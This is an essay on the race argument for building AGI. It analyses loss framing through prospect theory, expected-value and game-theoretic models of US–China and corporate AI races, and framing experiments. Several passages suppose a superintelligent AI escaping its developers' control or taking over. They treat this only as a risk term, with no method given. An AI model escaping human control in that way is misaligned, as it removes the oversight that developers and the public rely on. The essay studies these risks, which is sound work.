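# "If We Don't Build It, Rivals Will": Loss-Framed Arguments and AI Decisions

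## The argument and what a loss frame is

The race argument for artificial intelligence is that a company or country should build powerful AI because a rival will build it otherwise, and holding back means losing to that rival. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, made a short version of the argument in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015 (printed in full in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He thought humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Governments now use the argument too, mostly about the United States and China. The argument is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, or about the superintelligence that some researchers expect soon after.

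In steps, the argument runs:

1. The rival will build the technology whether or not we do (the inevitability premise).
2. It is worse if the rival builds it first than if we do (the comparative-harm premise).
3. So we should build it, and build it before the rival does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*, but they first reconstruct the case for it and identify four assumptions behind it. Two support the inevitability premise: that AGI will soon be technically feasible, and that some other actor is racing towards it or probably will. The other two support the comparative-harm premise: that controlling AGI when competitors do not gives an actor a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world, and that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage.

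The inevitability premise has a weak and a strong version, and people slide between them. The weak version, that somebody will eventually build AGI, is fairly easy to believe. Step 1 needs the strong version, that this particular rival will build it soon and nothing we do makes a difference. The claim that we make no difference is most doubtful when each side is watching the other. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, model a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that both hold back and races only if it believes the other will. In that situation, the rival may well build the technology, but the premise is still false because the rival builds it in response to us. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suspect the present contest is similar. They do not think China is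 yet bent on racing to superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold.

The comparative-harm premise needs to specify for whom a rival's win would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define the racing view by national self-interest, and note that a moral version needs the further claim that the world as a whole does better if we win. Someone might hold, for example, that a liberal democracy would be less likely to abuse its dominance. Both sides can be right on the self-interested reading, since each would suffer under the other, but at most one can be right on the moral reading.

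The premise also compares only two outcomes, the rival getting there first and us getting there first, and leaves out any harm from racing itself. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race. The rival may overtake us, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of AI far more intelligent than they are. The danger of losing control depends little on who wins, because an AI that escapes its American developers is no better for Americans than one that escapes Chinese developers. If racing raises that danger enough, step 3 can be bad advice even if steps 1 and 2 are true.

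Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely, gives the proponents' answer to this. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he argued that a leader can "cash in" part of a healthy lead, slowing down near the end to get safety right. On this view, a lead gives the leader extra time. Choosing how much of that time to use, and at what risk, is then an ordinary decision under uncertainty, so it can illustrate what a loss frame is.

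### Real losses, loss frames and false beliefs

Suppose a country leads its rival by nine months in frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. If its government slows down for extra safety work, it keeps a six-month lead for certain. If it races, there is a 65 percent chance that it keeps all nine months and a 35 percent chance that something goes wrong, such as thieves copying its models, and the lead disappears. An official who opposes slowing down tells the cabinet that slowing down would throw away a third of the country's lead.

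The official is right. Slowing leaves the country with three months less than it has now, and if those months matter for its security, the country faces a real prospect of loss however the argument is worded.

The official has also chosen how to describe the options. A colleague could say, just as truthfully, that slowing secures a six-month lead, while racing carries a more than one-in-three chance of having no lead. The two agree on the options and probabilities but use different reference points. A reference point is the state of affairs from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. The official counts down from a nine-month lead, while the colleague counts up from zero. A loss frame, like the official's, describes outcomes as losses from what one has or expects. On the rational theory of choice, equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same preferences, a rule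 that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992) call description invariance in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. If the cabinet would race after hearing the official but slow down after hearing the colleague, the frame has distorted its decision.

Suppose instead that the rival is two years behind, or has no programme to build AGI at all. The official is then wrong about the facts, and counting in gains would not fix that, because the colleague's version starts from the same wrong estimate of the rival. In *Risk-Taking in International Politics*, which applies prospect theory to American foreign policy, McDermott (1998) separates judgment (assessing how likely events are) from decision making (evaluating what the options are worth), and she applies prospect theory only to decision making. Judgment has its own biases, including representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something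 is by what it resembles. Her political examples are the analogies to Munich, Pearl Harbor and Vietnam that leaders apply to a current case. An official who sees a rival's research programme as another Pearl Harbor may misjudge the rival before weighing any gains or losses.

McDermott also observes that judgments made before a choice shape how people frame it, so the two kinds of error can reinforce each other. Someone who overestimates the rival will naturally describe every delay as a step towards defeat. Still, the two errors can be tested for separately. Better evidence about the rival should correct a false belief, while redescribing the options with the evidence held fixed can reveal the effect of a frame. If the case for racing holds up under both tests, the loss was probably real.

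A willingness to run large risks is, on its own, weak evidence of a loss frame, even when a statement sounds like pure loss framing. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated losing to the adversary as worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable. An official who reasons this way may be influenced by a loss frame. But the official may also overestimate the rival, or may have thought it through and sincerely consider subjugation worse than a gamble with extinction. One can find that last view appalling, but it is a value judgment that could stay the same however the choice is described.

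### How prospect theory works

Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, by gains and losses from a reference point. Its authors offer it as a description of what people do, with no suggestion that people ought to choose this way. The first version dates from 1979, and the 1992 paper supplied the formulas that most later work uses. One formula gives the subjective value v of an outcome:

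- for a gain of x: v = x^0.88
- for a loss of x: v = −2.25 × (x^0.88)

The exponent is below 1, so each additional unit counts for a little less than the one before. Under this formula, losing nine months feels only about 2.6 times as bad as losing three, although the loss is three times as large. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

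A second formula turns the probability p of an outcome into a decision weight w:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), with c = 0.61 for gains and c = 0.69 for losses

People who follow prospect theory's weighting function act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and moderate and high probabilities were smaller. A 5 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.11, and a 65 percent chance of a gain gets about 0.50. The value of a gamble with a single non-zero outcome is the value of that outcome multiplied by the weight of its probability.

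The parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure sums of money. A cabinet's parameters probably wouldn't match them exactly, but the example of the invented country still illustrates the mechanism.

Slowing yields 6 expected months, slightly more than the 0.65 × 9 = 5.85 from racing. Counted as gains from zero, slowing is worth 6^0.88, or about 4.84, and racing is worth 0.50 × 9^0.88, or about 3.48, so the government slows down. Counted as losses from nine, slowing is a sure loss of three months, worth about −5.92, and racing is a 35 percent chance of losing nine, worth about −5.60. The government now races, although no fact about the rival or the technology has changed.

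The preference for the gamble comes from what the theory calls risk seeking in losses, which the curvature of the value formula produces here. A nine-month loss feels less than three times as bad as a three-month loss, so a 35 percent chance of it feels better than losing three months for sure. Loss aversion does not explain the reversal, because its factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the loss frame and cancels. The government would still race if the factor were 1 or 10.

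Probability weighting favours slowing strongly in the gain frame, where the 65 percent chance of keeping the lead is weighted as only about 50 percent. It also favours slowing very slightly in the loss frame, where the 35 percent chance of losing it is weighted as about 36 percent. If that chance were above roughly 38 percent, weighting would favour the gamble instead. Curvature and weighting together create the gap between the two frames, but with these numbers curvature alone would be enough to reverse the choice and weighting alone would not.

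One measure of the effect is the highest chance of losing the whole lead that the government would accept for a chance to keep all nine months. Going by expected months, it should accept up to 33 percent, the break-even point. In the loss frame it would accept up to about 38 percent, and in the gain frame only about 11. Most of the difference between the frames therefore comes from extra caution in the gain frame. In this example, a loss frame can tip a close decision, but it would be a poor explanation for a government that raced when racing was far worse than slowing.

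Loss aversion itself favours caution when a gamble could leave one either better or worse off than the reference point. Suppose the government has already announced the slower schedule and has come to regard a six-month lead as normal, so that slowing counts as neither a gain nor a loss. Racing has a 65 percent chance of adding three months to the lead and a 35 percent chance of removing six, an average loss of only 0.15 months. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and value is otherwise linear, the gamble is worth about −2.8, and the government will reject it. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reluctance with money. Their median subject needed a possible gain of 202 dollars to accept an even chance of losing 100.

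With the full formulas, the same two options come out as follows.

| The government counts from | Slowing | Racing | It chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| no lead (0 months) | 4.84 | −/+ 0 or 9 months: 3.48 | slowing |
| today's lead (9 months) | −5.92 | −5.60 | racing |
| the lead it will have after slowing (6 months) | 0 | −2.60 | slowing |

*Confusions of Loss Aversion and Risk Attitude in International Relations* (Carlson and Dacey, 2006) addresses a common mistake in the study of foreign policy, the idea that loss aversion makes people gamble. Knowing that a government feared a loss is not enough to predict whether it will take a risk or avoid one. An analyst also has to know the reference point from which the government measured gains and losses, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that no formal theory of framing exists to identify it. An analyst who picks the reference point after seeing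 the decision can make prospect theory fit nearly any outcome, so evidence for the reference point has to come from somewhere else, such as what officials said before they chose.

### Small chances of catastrophe

The nine-month example involves a moderate chance of a moderate loss. Many people who worry about AI races have in mind a small chance of an enormous loss, for which the theory predicts risk aversion instead of risk seeking. Tversky and Kahneman call the full set of tendencies the fourfold pattern. The table shows the pattern, with the median sum that their subjects treated as equal in value to each gamble.

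| | Small probability | High probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Risk seeking: a 5% chance of winning 100 dollars is worth 14 | Risk averse: a 95% chance of winning 100 dollars is worth 78 |
| Losses | Risk averse: a 5% chance of losing 100 dollars is as bad as losing 8 | Risk seeking: a 95% chance of losing 100 dollars is as bad as losing 84 |

People buy insurance because they are averse to unlikely losses. The median subject treated a 1 percent chance of losing $400, an expected loss of $4, as equal to a certain loss of $14. Of the 25 subjects, 22 showed all four tendencies. The other three mostly gambled when the chance of loss was small, so we can infer little from the median about the particular person in charge.

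In a version of the invented country's choice that includes a possible catastrophe, racing carries a 5 percent chance of a disaster that the government considers as bad as losing 100 months of lead, and the chance of keeping the nine months falls from 65 to 60 percent. A loss frame alone does not get this government to race. Even when outcomes are counted as losses from a nine-month lead, the value of racing drops to about −18.8, against −5.92 for slowing. Racing would still be worse than slowing without probability weighting, at about −11.9, and weighting lowers its value further by treating the 5 percent chance as 11 percent.

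So if officials do race despite a risk they acknowledge, there must be another explanation. They may have left the risk out of their calculation. Tversky and Kahneman warn that their weighting function is unreliable near zero, where people either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether. A government that ignores the risk of disaster is back in the original example, where it races. Or officials may see defeat as dreadful and nearly certain if they slow down. Then they are in the lower right cell of the table, choosing between a sure loss and a gamble, and the theory predicts risk seeking. "Better dead than Red" fits that cell well. The numbers also can't be safely extrapolated to human extinction, because Tversky and Kahneman expect aversion to small chances of loss only when the outcomes are not extreme, and their largest stake was 400 dollars.

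In *Prospect theory and foreign policy decision-making*, Vis and Kuijpers (2018) note that applications of the theory to foreign policy typically ignore probability weighting, although it is a crucial component. These applications use a simpler rule, that people are cautious when things are going well and take risks when things are going badly. McDermott sums it up with the adage "desperate people do desperate things." The rule works for moderate and high chances of loss but is wrong for small ones, and the dispute over AI is partly about whether the chance of catastrophe is small.

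O'Neill (1998) raises a more basic objection in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*: calling someone risk averse or risk seeking in the economist's sense requires a goal measured on an interval scale, where equal steps are equal amounts, and decisions in international politics rarely have one. The example is tidy because months of lead look like such a scale. But if a safety programme needs eight months and is useless with six, racing is the sensible choice in that example, and no frame is needed to explain it. When a single decision involves security, prestige and survival, even the word "moderate" becomes hard to apply.

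Taking risks when behind also doesn't always reflect a person's attitude to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play an AI-race game. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development, but their individually measured risk preferences did not explain their choices.

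## When building first is a sound response to a rival

To tell whether a loss frame distorted a decision to race, one needs to know what someone without a framing bias would have chosen. Such a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the larger total. Calling the outcomes gains or losses doesn't change the choice. The numbers below are invented, and O'Neill's doubt about putting national survival on a scale applies to them too, so they are mainly useful for showing which beliefs the decision depends on.

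### An expected-value model

Let the best outcome, in which we build AGI first and safely, be worth 1, and let a catastrophe be worth 0. The model needs six more quantities:

- v = 0.5, the value to us if the rival builds AGI first and safely
- s = 0.8, the value if nobody builds it
- r, the probability that the rival builds if we abstain
- c_R = 0.1, the risk of catastrophe if only the rival builds
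- w = 0.7, the probability that we come first if we build
- c = 0.2, the overall risk of catastrophe if we build

Abstaining is worth r(1 − c_R)v + (1 − r)s.

Building is worth (1 − c)(w + (1 − w)v).

With these numbers, building is worth 0.68. Abstaining is worth 0.485 if the rival is 90 percent likely to build, but 0.695 if the rival is 30 percent likely to. Building is the better choice whenever r, the rival's chance of building, is above about 0.34, so the race argument can work here even if the inevitability premise isn't literally true.

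If r is 0.9, building is better as long as c is below about 0.43. An unbiased decision-maker with these values would accept a two-in-five risk of catastrophe, which is one reason why accepting a large risk is weak evidence of a loss frame on its own. This result depends on setting the value of a rival's victory at 0.5, halfway between the best outcome and catastrophe. The table shows the break-even points under other assumptions.

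| What changes | Building is worth | Build if r is above | At r = 0.9, build if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| The rival's victory is much worse (v = 0.2) | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Catastrophe dwarfs everything else (v = 0.9, s = 0.95) | 0.78 | never | 0.15 |
| The race is even (w = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Our own victory is worth only 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
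| Building adds a 10 percent risk of a war as bad as catastrophe | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The value of a world without AGI, s, also matters. If s were 0.6, building would be the better choice even if the rival had no programme. Someone who expects enormous benefits from AGI may well think this, but then the rival isn't their reason for building.

So far we have assumed that our decision doesn't affect r or c. Suppose instead that competing makes us hurry, which raises c from 0.2 to 0.3. The value of building falls to about 0.60, and building is now the better choice only if the rival is at least 59 percent likely to build. At c = 0.45, building is the worse choice even if r is 0.9.

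The effect on r is easier to miss. In the formula, r is the probability that the rival builds if we don't, which we can't observe once we have started building. If the rival is 90 percent likely to build while we race but only 30 percent likely to build if we don't, an official who uses 0.9 for r values abstaining at 0.485 when it is worth 0.695.

Provoking the rival also makes building worth less. The formula for building assumes that the rival competes. Suppose that building alone, without hurry, carries a 10 percent risk and so is worth 0.9. If the rival is 30 percent likely to build whatever we do, building is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.834, well above the 0.695 from abstaining. If the rival starts out equally interested in AGI but our programme makes it certain to compete, building is worth only 0.68, and we should have abstained.

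### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

When both sides reason this way, each side's best choice can depend on the other's, and the problem becomes a game. The table assumes that both sides have the values above and an equal chance of coming first if both build. It sets the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent if one side builds and 20 percent if both do. Each cell lists our payoff first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
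|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.45, 0.90 |
| **We build** | 0.90, 0.45 | 0.60, 0.60 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 0.60, when both could have had 0.80 if both held back. A promise to hold back is of little use here without enforcement, because each side gains by breaking it.

Now raise the risk to 30 percent if one side builds and 40 percent if both do.

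| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.35, 0.70 |
| **We build** | 0.70, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.45 |

This is a stag hunt, which *The Manhattan Trap* calls a trust dilemma. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. We still want to build if the rival builds, but no longer if the rival holds back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. With these payoffs, we should hold back if we think the rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. The game becomes a stag hunt when the risk from building alone passes 20 percent, because a solo victory is then worth less than a world in which nobody builds.

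Most published models of the AI race have a switch of this kind. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, and that each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that builds it first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose K because of the added danger. A country at the normal pace has a probability x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating against a slower rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) before K is subtracted. If that gain exceeds K, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the race is a coordination game with the same two equilibria as a stag hunt. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, the gain is 1.8, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if K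 is 1 and a coordination game if K is 3.

The model therefore doesn't show which game the United States and China are in, despite the report's title. Abraham and colleagues think the answer depends on how both governments perceive the risks and rewards. In either game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, since it will suffer the shared harm anyway. That result holds only if a second accelerating country adds no danger, an assumption the RAND researchers list as a limitation. In the example, if our joining in added more than 1.8 to the harm, we should hold back even if we were certain the rival was racing.

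Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts describes a similar switch in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In her ordinary arms race, each side loses one unit if it builds weapons, and the better-armed side takes ten units from the other. She then adds a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed if either side builds. Building alone now yields −1 on average, against 0 if nobody builds, so each side does best by copying the other. With her numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of doom is below 45 percent and a stag hunt if it is between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, building is a mistake whatever the other side does. Grace stresses that she made up the numbers, and she concludes only that nobody should take the arms race for granted.

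*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If winning is worth W, losing control of AI is worth D (a negative number) and a world where nobody builds is worth 0, the change happens once the chance of losing control exceeds W / (W + |D|). That threshold is 10 percent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay's title is too strong, since the race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold, and a government that expects huge benefits and little danger could be in that range. But the essay points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of AI takeover at 10 percent or more.

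The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival. Fear of defeat can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because that change depends on whether we would build if the rival held back. But fear of defeat does raise how confident we must be that the rival will hold back before we should do the same. Suppose W = 1, D = −9 and the chance of losing control is 20 percent. If defeat is worth −1, we should hold back when the rival is at least 44 percent likely to hold back. If defeat is worth −5, that threshold rises to 71 percent. So a loss frame that exaggerated defeat could still wreck an agreement that both sides would have kept.

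The race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, only if the risk of catastrophe is above the threshold. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman treat it as one because they think any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or domestic upheaval would make both countries prefer a world without superintelligence. But a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is hardly negligible, and the first table above is still a prisoner's dilemma at that risk. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds, and that there is a 20 percent chance China builds if it doesn't. The United States would still build if its government considered Chinese dominance as bad as extinction.

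A stag hunt can also end badly even if neither player makes a mistake. If the rival is certain to build and the risk is the same whether or not we join, the factor (1 − c) multiplies the value of both our options, so it does not affect which is better. Even at a 90 percent risk, building is worth 0.075 in an even race and abstaining 0.05, although mutual restraint would be worth 0.8. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the range in which players race at a loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the harm from ruin grows. Greater harm raises the prize needed to make AGI worth building, but does not change the prize at which players rush to pre-empt each other. The paper cites the acceleration of 2024 and 2025, amid expert warnings, as consistent with this, but the acceleration is equally consistent with governments not believing the warnings.

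Companies can also fall into either pattern. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose when to release a possibly unsafe AI product. Sometimes a race to the bottom is the only equilibrium. In other cases it is one of several, and each firm releases early because it expects the other to, which the paper calls a race driven by the fear of missing out. Firms can also wait too long, hoping to learn from a competitor's release.

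The fact that people are racing doesn't establish any of this. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace pictures cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. That the cities are racing doesn't show that being first is in their interest.

### The case for racing and the replies to it

Those who want to race usually argue first that whoever builds AGI first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so holding back would risk permanent defeat. Hunter Ash, in a 2026 post quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but in the view of those who fear AGI, building it is the same act as "firing" it. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

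This belief corresponds to v = 0.2 in the table of break-even points, and it makes a big difference. If the rival is 90 percent likely to build, we should now race at any risk of catastrophe up to 68 percent. The break-even r hardly moves, though, because we might race and still lose, and losing that way is now worse too.

One reply is that the advantage might not be decisive. Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose its will. The comparison is loose, since superintelligence might create a much wider gap than existed in those wars. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

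Katzke and Futerman instead accept the premise and argue that it is a reason not to race. A rival who expects to be at our mercy has a strong motive to attack our data centres before we finish. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, we could avoid a serious risk of war only if the rival didn't understand what was at stake, if we could keep the project secret, or if the rival thought it could win. But if the rival didn't understand the stakes, we would have no reason to race. Such a large project is unlikely to stay secret, and if the rival thought it could win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. They also argue that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it. Anyone who lowers v because superintelligence would be overwhelming should therefore raise c as well.

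Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers: being overtaken, loss of control, and war. The model already includes the first as 1 − w and the second as part of c, but war needs its own term. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, since both leading countries have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that AI's power is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A 10 percent risk of a catastrophic war would raise the break-even r from 0.34 to 0.54, which would not rule out racing against a rival who was almost certain to build.

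Advocates of racing also doubt that any agreement would hold. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could break out of it and reach superintelligence before the other had time to respond. The repeated version of the RAND model partly supports him. If AGI may arrive in the next round, there may be no later round in which to punish a country that cheats. If AGI is far off, the threat of future retaliation can keep both countries at the normal pace, provided that they are better off in the meantime when both hold back than when both accelerate.

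Katzke and Futerman answer that verification doesn't need to be close to perfect in a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0, so a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They expect large data centres to be visible from outside, which would let each side monitor the other without exposing many secrets. Relying on this visibility is probably the weakest part of their case over the long run. They concede that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites would make control harder, and Rendall and colleagues expect that actors will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

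Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a different, self-enforcing kind of pact. The laggard gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

Seeking an international agreement is better than racing if it has more than about a 12 percent chance of success, according to a simulation in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024). On a scale where AGI built by an international consortium is worth 1, racing scored 0.754 and leaving the field to China scored 0.722. Seeking a consortium scored 0.748 with a 10 percent chance of success and 0.774 with a 20 percent chance. Where racing comes out ahead, the margin is small,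 and the simulation assumes that China builds AGI even if the United States abstains. It also uses a 10 percent chance of doom if the United States wins, while niplav's personal estimate was about 55 percent.

A third argument is that an authoritarian government with superintelligence might entrench itself permanently, so even a safe Chinese victory could be terrible. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, but reply that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Katzke and Futerman raise the same concern about the few people who would control such a system, and add that a race would push the project into secrecy. If this danger cuts the value of an American victory from 1 to 0.8, the break-even r nearly doubles, to 0.66. Someone who trusts American institutions much more than Chinese ones can accept this point and still favor racing a rival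 that is likely to build, but they can't count every American victory as a victory for democracy.

Safety work is another option besides building or doing nothing. In one version of Grace's model, the opponent puts everything into speed, unaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the opponent is somewhat more likely than we are to waste or misuse a safe AGI. Our best strategy is still to put everything into safety, because the opponent gets half the benefit of our safety work, and that outweighs our lost chance of winning. This result depends on regarding a safe victory by the opponent as nearly as good as our own. If v is 0.5 and a rival is certain to build, abstaining would be worth only 0.5 even if our safety work removed all of the rival's risk, compared with 0.68 for building.

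## Experiments on loss framing and risk taking

People often choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses rather than gains, even though an expected-value calculation gives the same answer either way. The best-known demonstration is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 Americans. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

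Among the students who read about lives saved, 72 percent chose the first programme, the sure option, compared with only 22 percent of those who read about deaths. Both programmes leave 400 people dead on average, so neither choice is a mistake on its own. The problem is that about half the students' choices depended on the wording.

A frame can also lead people to an option that is plainly worse. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. In the first, 84 percent took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87 percent took a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, the two popular choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones give the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better either way.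 When they showed the combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them picked the better one.

Their respondents were especially reluctant to accept a loss described as certain. Most preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 100 lives to losing 75 lives for sure, although the gamble would kill 80 people on average. When the choice was between a 10 percent chance of losing 75 lives and an 8 percent chance of losing 100, most chose the first. In another version, there was a 10 percent chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and lives were in danger only if it did. In that case, one programme meant "a sure loss of 75 lives" and the other an 80 percent chance of losing 100. The overall chances were again 10 and 8 percent, but people chose as if the 75 deaths were certain.

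The race argument can take this form too. People who say that holding back means certain defeat usually mean that defeat is certain if the rival builds AGI. A listener who considers only that case may forget to ask how likely it is. This omission does more harm in a race than in the epidemic problem, because both epidemic programmes had the same result if the virus was absent, while racing carries risks even if the rival has no AGI programme.

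### How well the results have held up

Later researchers have usually found the disease effect, but smaller than in the original study. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reviews a 2014 replication by 36 research teams, whose combined estimate was about half the original. Piñon and Gambara (2005) pooled 51 framing studies from 1997 to 2003, with nearly 13,500 subjects, and found an average effect on risky choices of 0.437 standard deviations. An effect of that size is roughly equivalent to 40 percent of people gambling in a gain frame and 60 percent in a loss frame. In the original study, the figures were 28 and 78 percent.

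The psychologist David Mandel suggested that the effect might come from imprecise wording. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the sure option better in the gain frame than in the loss frame. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with precise wording and reported on their blog, Data Colada, that the effect remained.

When the political scientist James Druckman told one group both how many people would be saved and how many would die, its choices fell between those of the groups that had read only one version. That suggests hearing the options described both ways before voting would be an easy safeguard for a cabinet.

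Gaines tested framing during the pandemic, when the question no longer felt hypothetical. In September and October 2020, 1,000 Americans imagined being in charge of their state's COVID policy and chose between two ways of loosening restrictions, with the same numbers as in the disease problem. Choices under the gain and loss frames differed by only about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, the gap was about 20 points. That group was too small for a firm conclusion, but the result hints that framing can affect familiar and serious choices. Most of the 11 other pandemic estimates that Gaines collected were at least as large as the one from the 36 teams. The wording may also have mattered, because the gain version repeated the total of 600, which made it easier to notice that the options were equal on average.

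Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) report the largest test of prospect theory in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*. They gave 17 questions about money from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. The pooled answers matched the original results for 94 percent of the questions. Twelve of the 13 comparisons between questions also replicated, though 77 percent of the effects in individual countries were smaller than in 1979.

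One comparison tests framing alone. In one question, people imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of another 1,000. In the other, they imagine receiving 2,000 and then choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. People still gambled more when the options were described as losses, and this result replicated in all 19 countries.

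The least reliable result was the reflection effect, in which people's attitude to risk reverses when gains become losses of the same size. It replicated in 73 percent of the tests. All the failures involved gambles with a 25 percent chance or less of a gain or loss. In one of them, respondents were split almost evenly over both the gains and the losses, so there was no preference to reverse. When the probabilities were high, the reversal appeared in every country. The evidence for risk seeking in losses is therefore much stronger for an official who thinks defeat is likely than for one worried about an unlikely threat.

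### Estimates of loss aversion

The disease problem can't measure loss aversion, which cancels out when both options are losses. To measure it, researchers need gambles that mix gains and losses, such as an even chance of winning or losing money. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles. On average, a loss counted 1.955 times as much as an equal gain, with a 95 percent probability that the true mean is between 1.82 and 2.10. This is a little below the well-known estimate of 2.25, which came from a study of 25 graduate students.

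The estimates behind the average vary widely. In the 2021 working paper behind the article, the median estimate was 1.69, and a few very high values pulled the mean up. Two earlier, narrower meta-analyses found 1.31 for gambles that mix gains and losses and 1.49 for consumers choosing between brands. About half of the studies in the working paper drew their subjects from universities, and more than four-fifths used money as the reward, so there is little reason to expect the same number when the loss is months of technological lead.

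Greater loss aversion would not always make racing more attractive. It would favour racing only if officials saw defeat as a loss but the cost of an accident as a forgone gain, when an accident is more naturally seen as a loss too.

### Politicians, leaders and groups

Results from students with nothing at stake may not apply to people who make policy for a living. According to an account by Kahneman that Gaines cites, Tversky also found the framing effect among public-health officials, who reacted with "embarrassed silence" when he pointed out their inconsistency. This is an anecdote, but there is better evidence on elected politicians.

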